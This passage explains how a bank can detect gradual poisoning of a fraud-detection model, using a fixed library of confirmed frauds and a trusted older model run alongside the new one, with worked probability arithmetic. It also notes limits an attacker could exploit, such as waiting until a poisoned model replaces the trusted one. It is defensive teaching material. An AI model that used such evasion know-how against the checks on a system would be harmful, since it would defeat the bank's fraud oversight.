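Before deploying each new model, a bank can compare it with an older one it trusts. No published work seems to have tested this against gradual poisoning of a fraud detector, so the case for it relies on arithmetic and simple examples.

Suppose the bank keeps a fixed library of 10,000 confirmed frauds, 50 for each of 200 patterns. The trusted model catches 9,000 of them, including 45 of the 50 transfers to new foreign payees. A new model catches only 30 of those 50 and does equally well on everything else. Overall recall falls only from 90% to 89.85%, but recall for this pattern falls from 90% to 60%. The bank's usual figures can leave out frauds that the model misses, but this test counts them because their labels are already confirmed. The bank has to store each fraud with the customer's history from that time, or later payments would change its features.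 It also needs to know how much the results normally vary, since a random forest can give slightly different results each time the bank refits it on the same data.

The library can miss a change that happens between its examples. In the earlier decision tree example, accepted frauds moved the boundary from €500 to €674.50, but the tree still flagged the known fraud of €700. To detect the change, the bank could add artificial copies of that fraud at €550, €600 and €650. A library also can't cover a kind of fraud that nobody has reported.

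The trusted model can keep running in the background after the new model's release. A gradual attack depends on getting payments accepted that the original detector would have flagged, so its later rounds should appear among the payments that the two models classify differently. Suppose the new model passes 500 payments a day that the trusted one would flag, and 20 of these are the thief's. Since that is 4% of the 500, checking 74 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding one of the thief's. Checking at random among all 200,000 daily payments would take about 30,000 checks for the same chance.

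This advantage shrinks as honest behaviour changes. If the disagreements grow to 20,000 a day, the thief's share of them falls to 0.1%, and staff must make about 3,000 checks. The bank therefore has to replace the trusted model from time to time, and a patient attacker can wait for a poisoned model to take its place. An attacker who makes honest purchases can also pass any telephone check.

The library of old fraud patterns needs updating too. If many customers start sending money abroad by phone, a good new model should pass these payments even if they resemble an old fraud pattern, but a strict release test would then block the model. Staff can check a random sample of such payments before they drop the pattern from the library. If 300 checks find no fraud, the bank can be 95% confident that the fraud rate among these payments is below 1%. The rate could still be almost five times the usual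 0.2%. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% with the same confidence would take about 1,500 checks that find no fraud.
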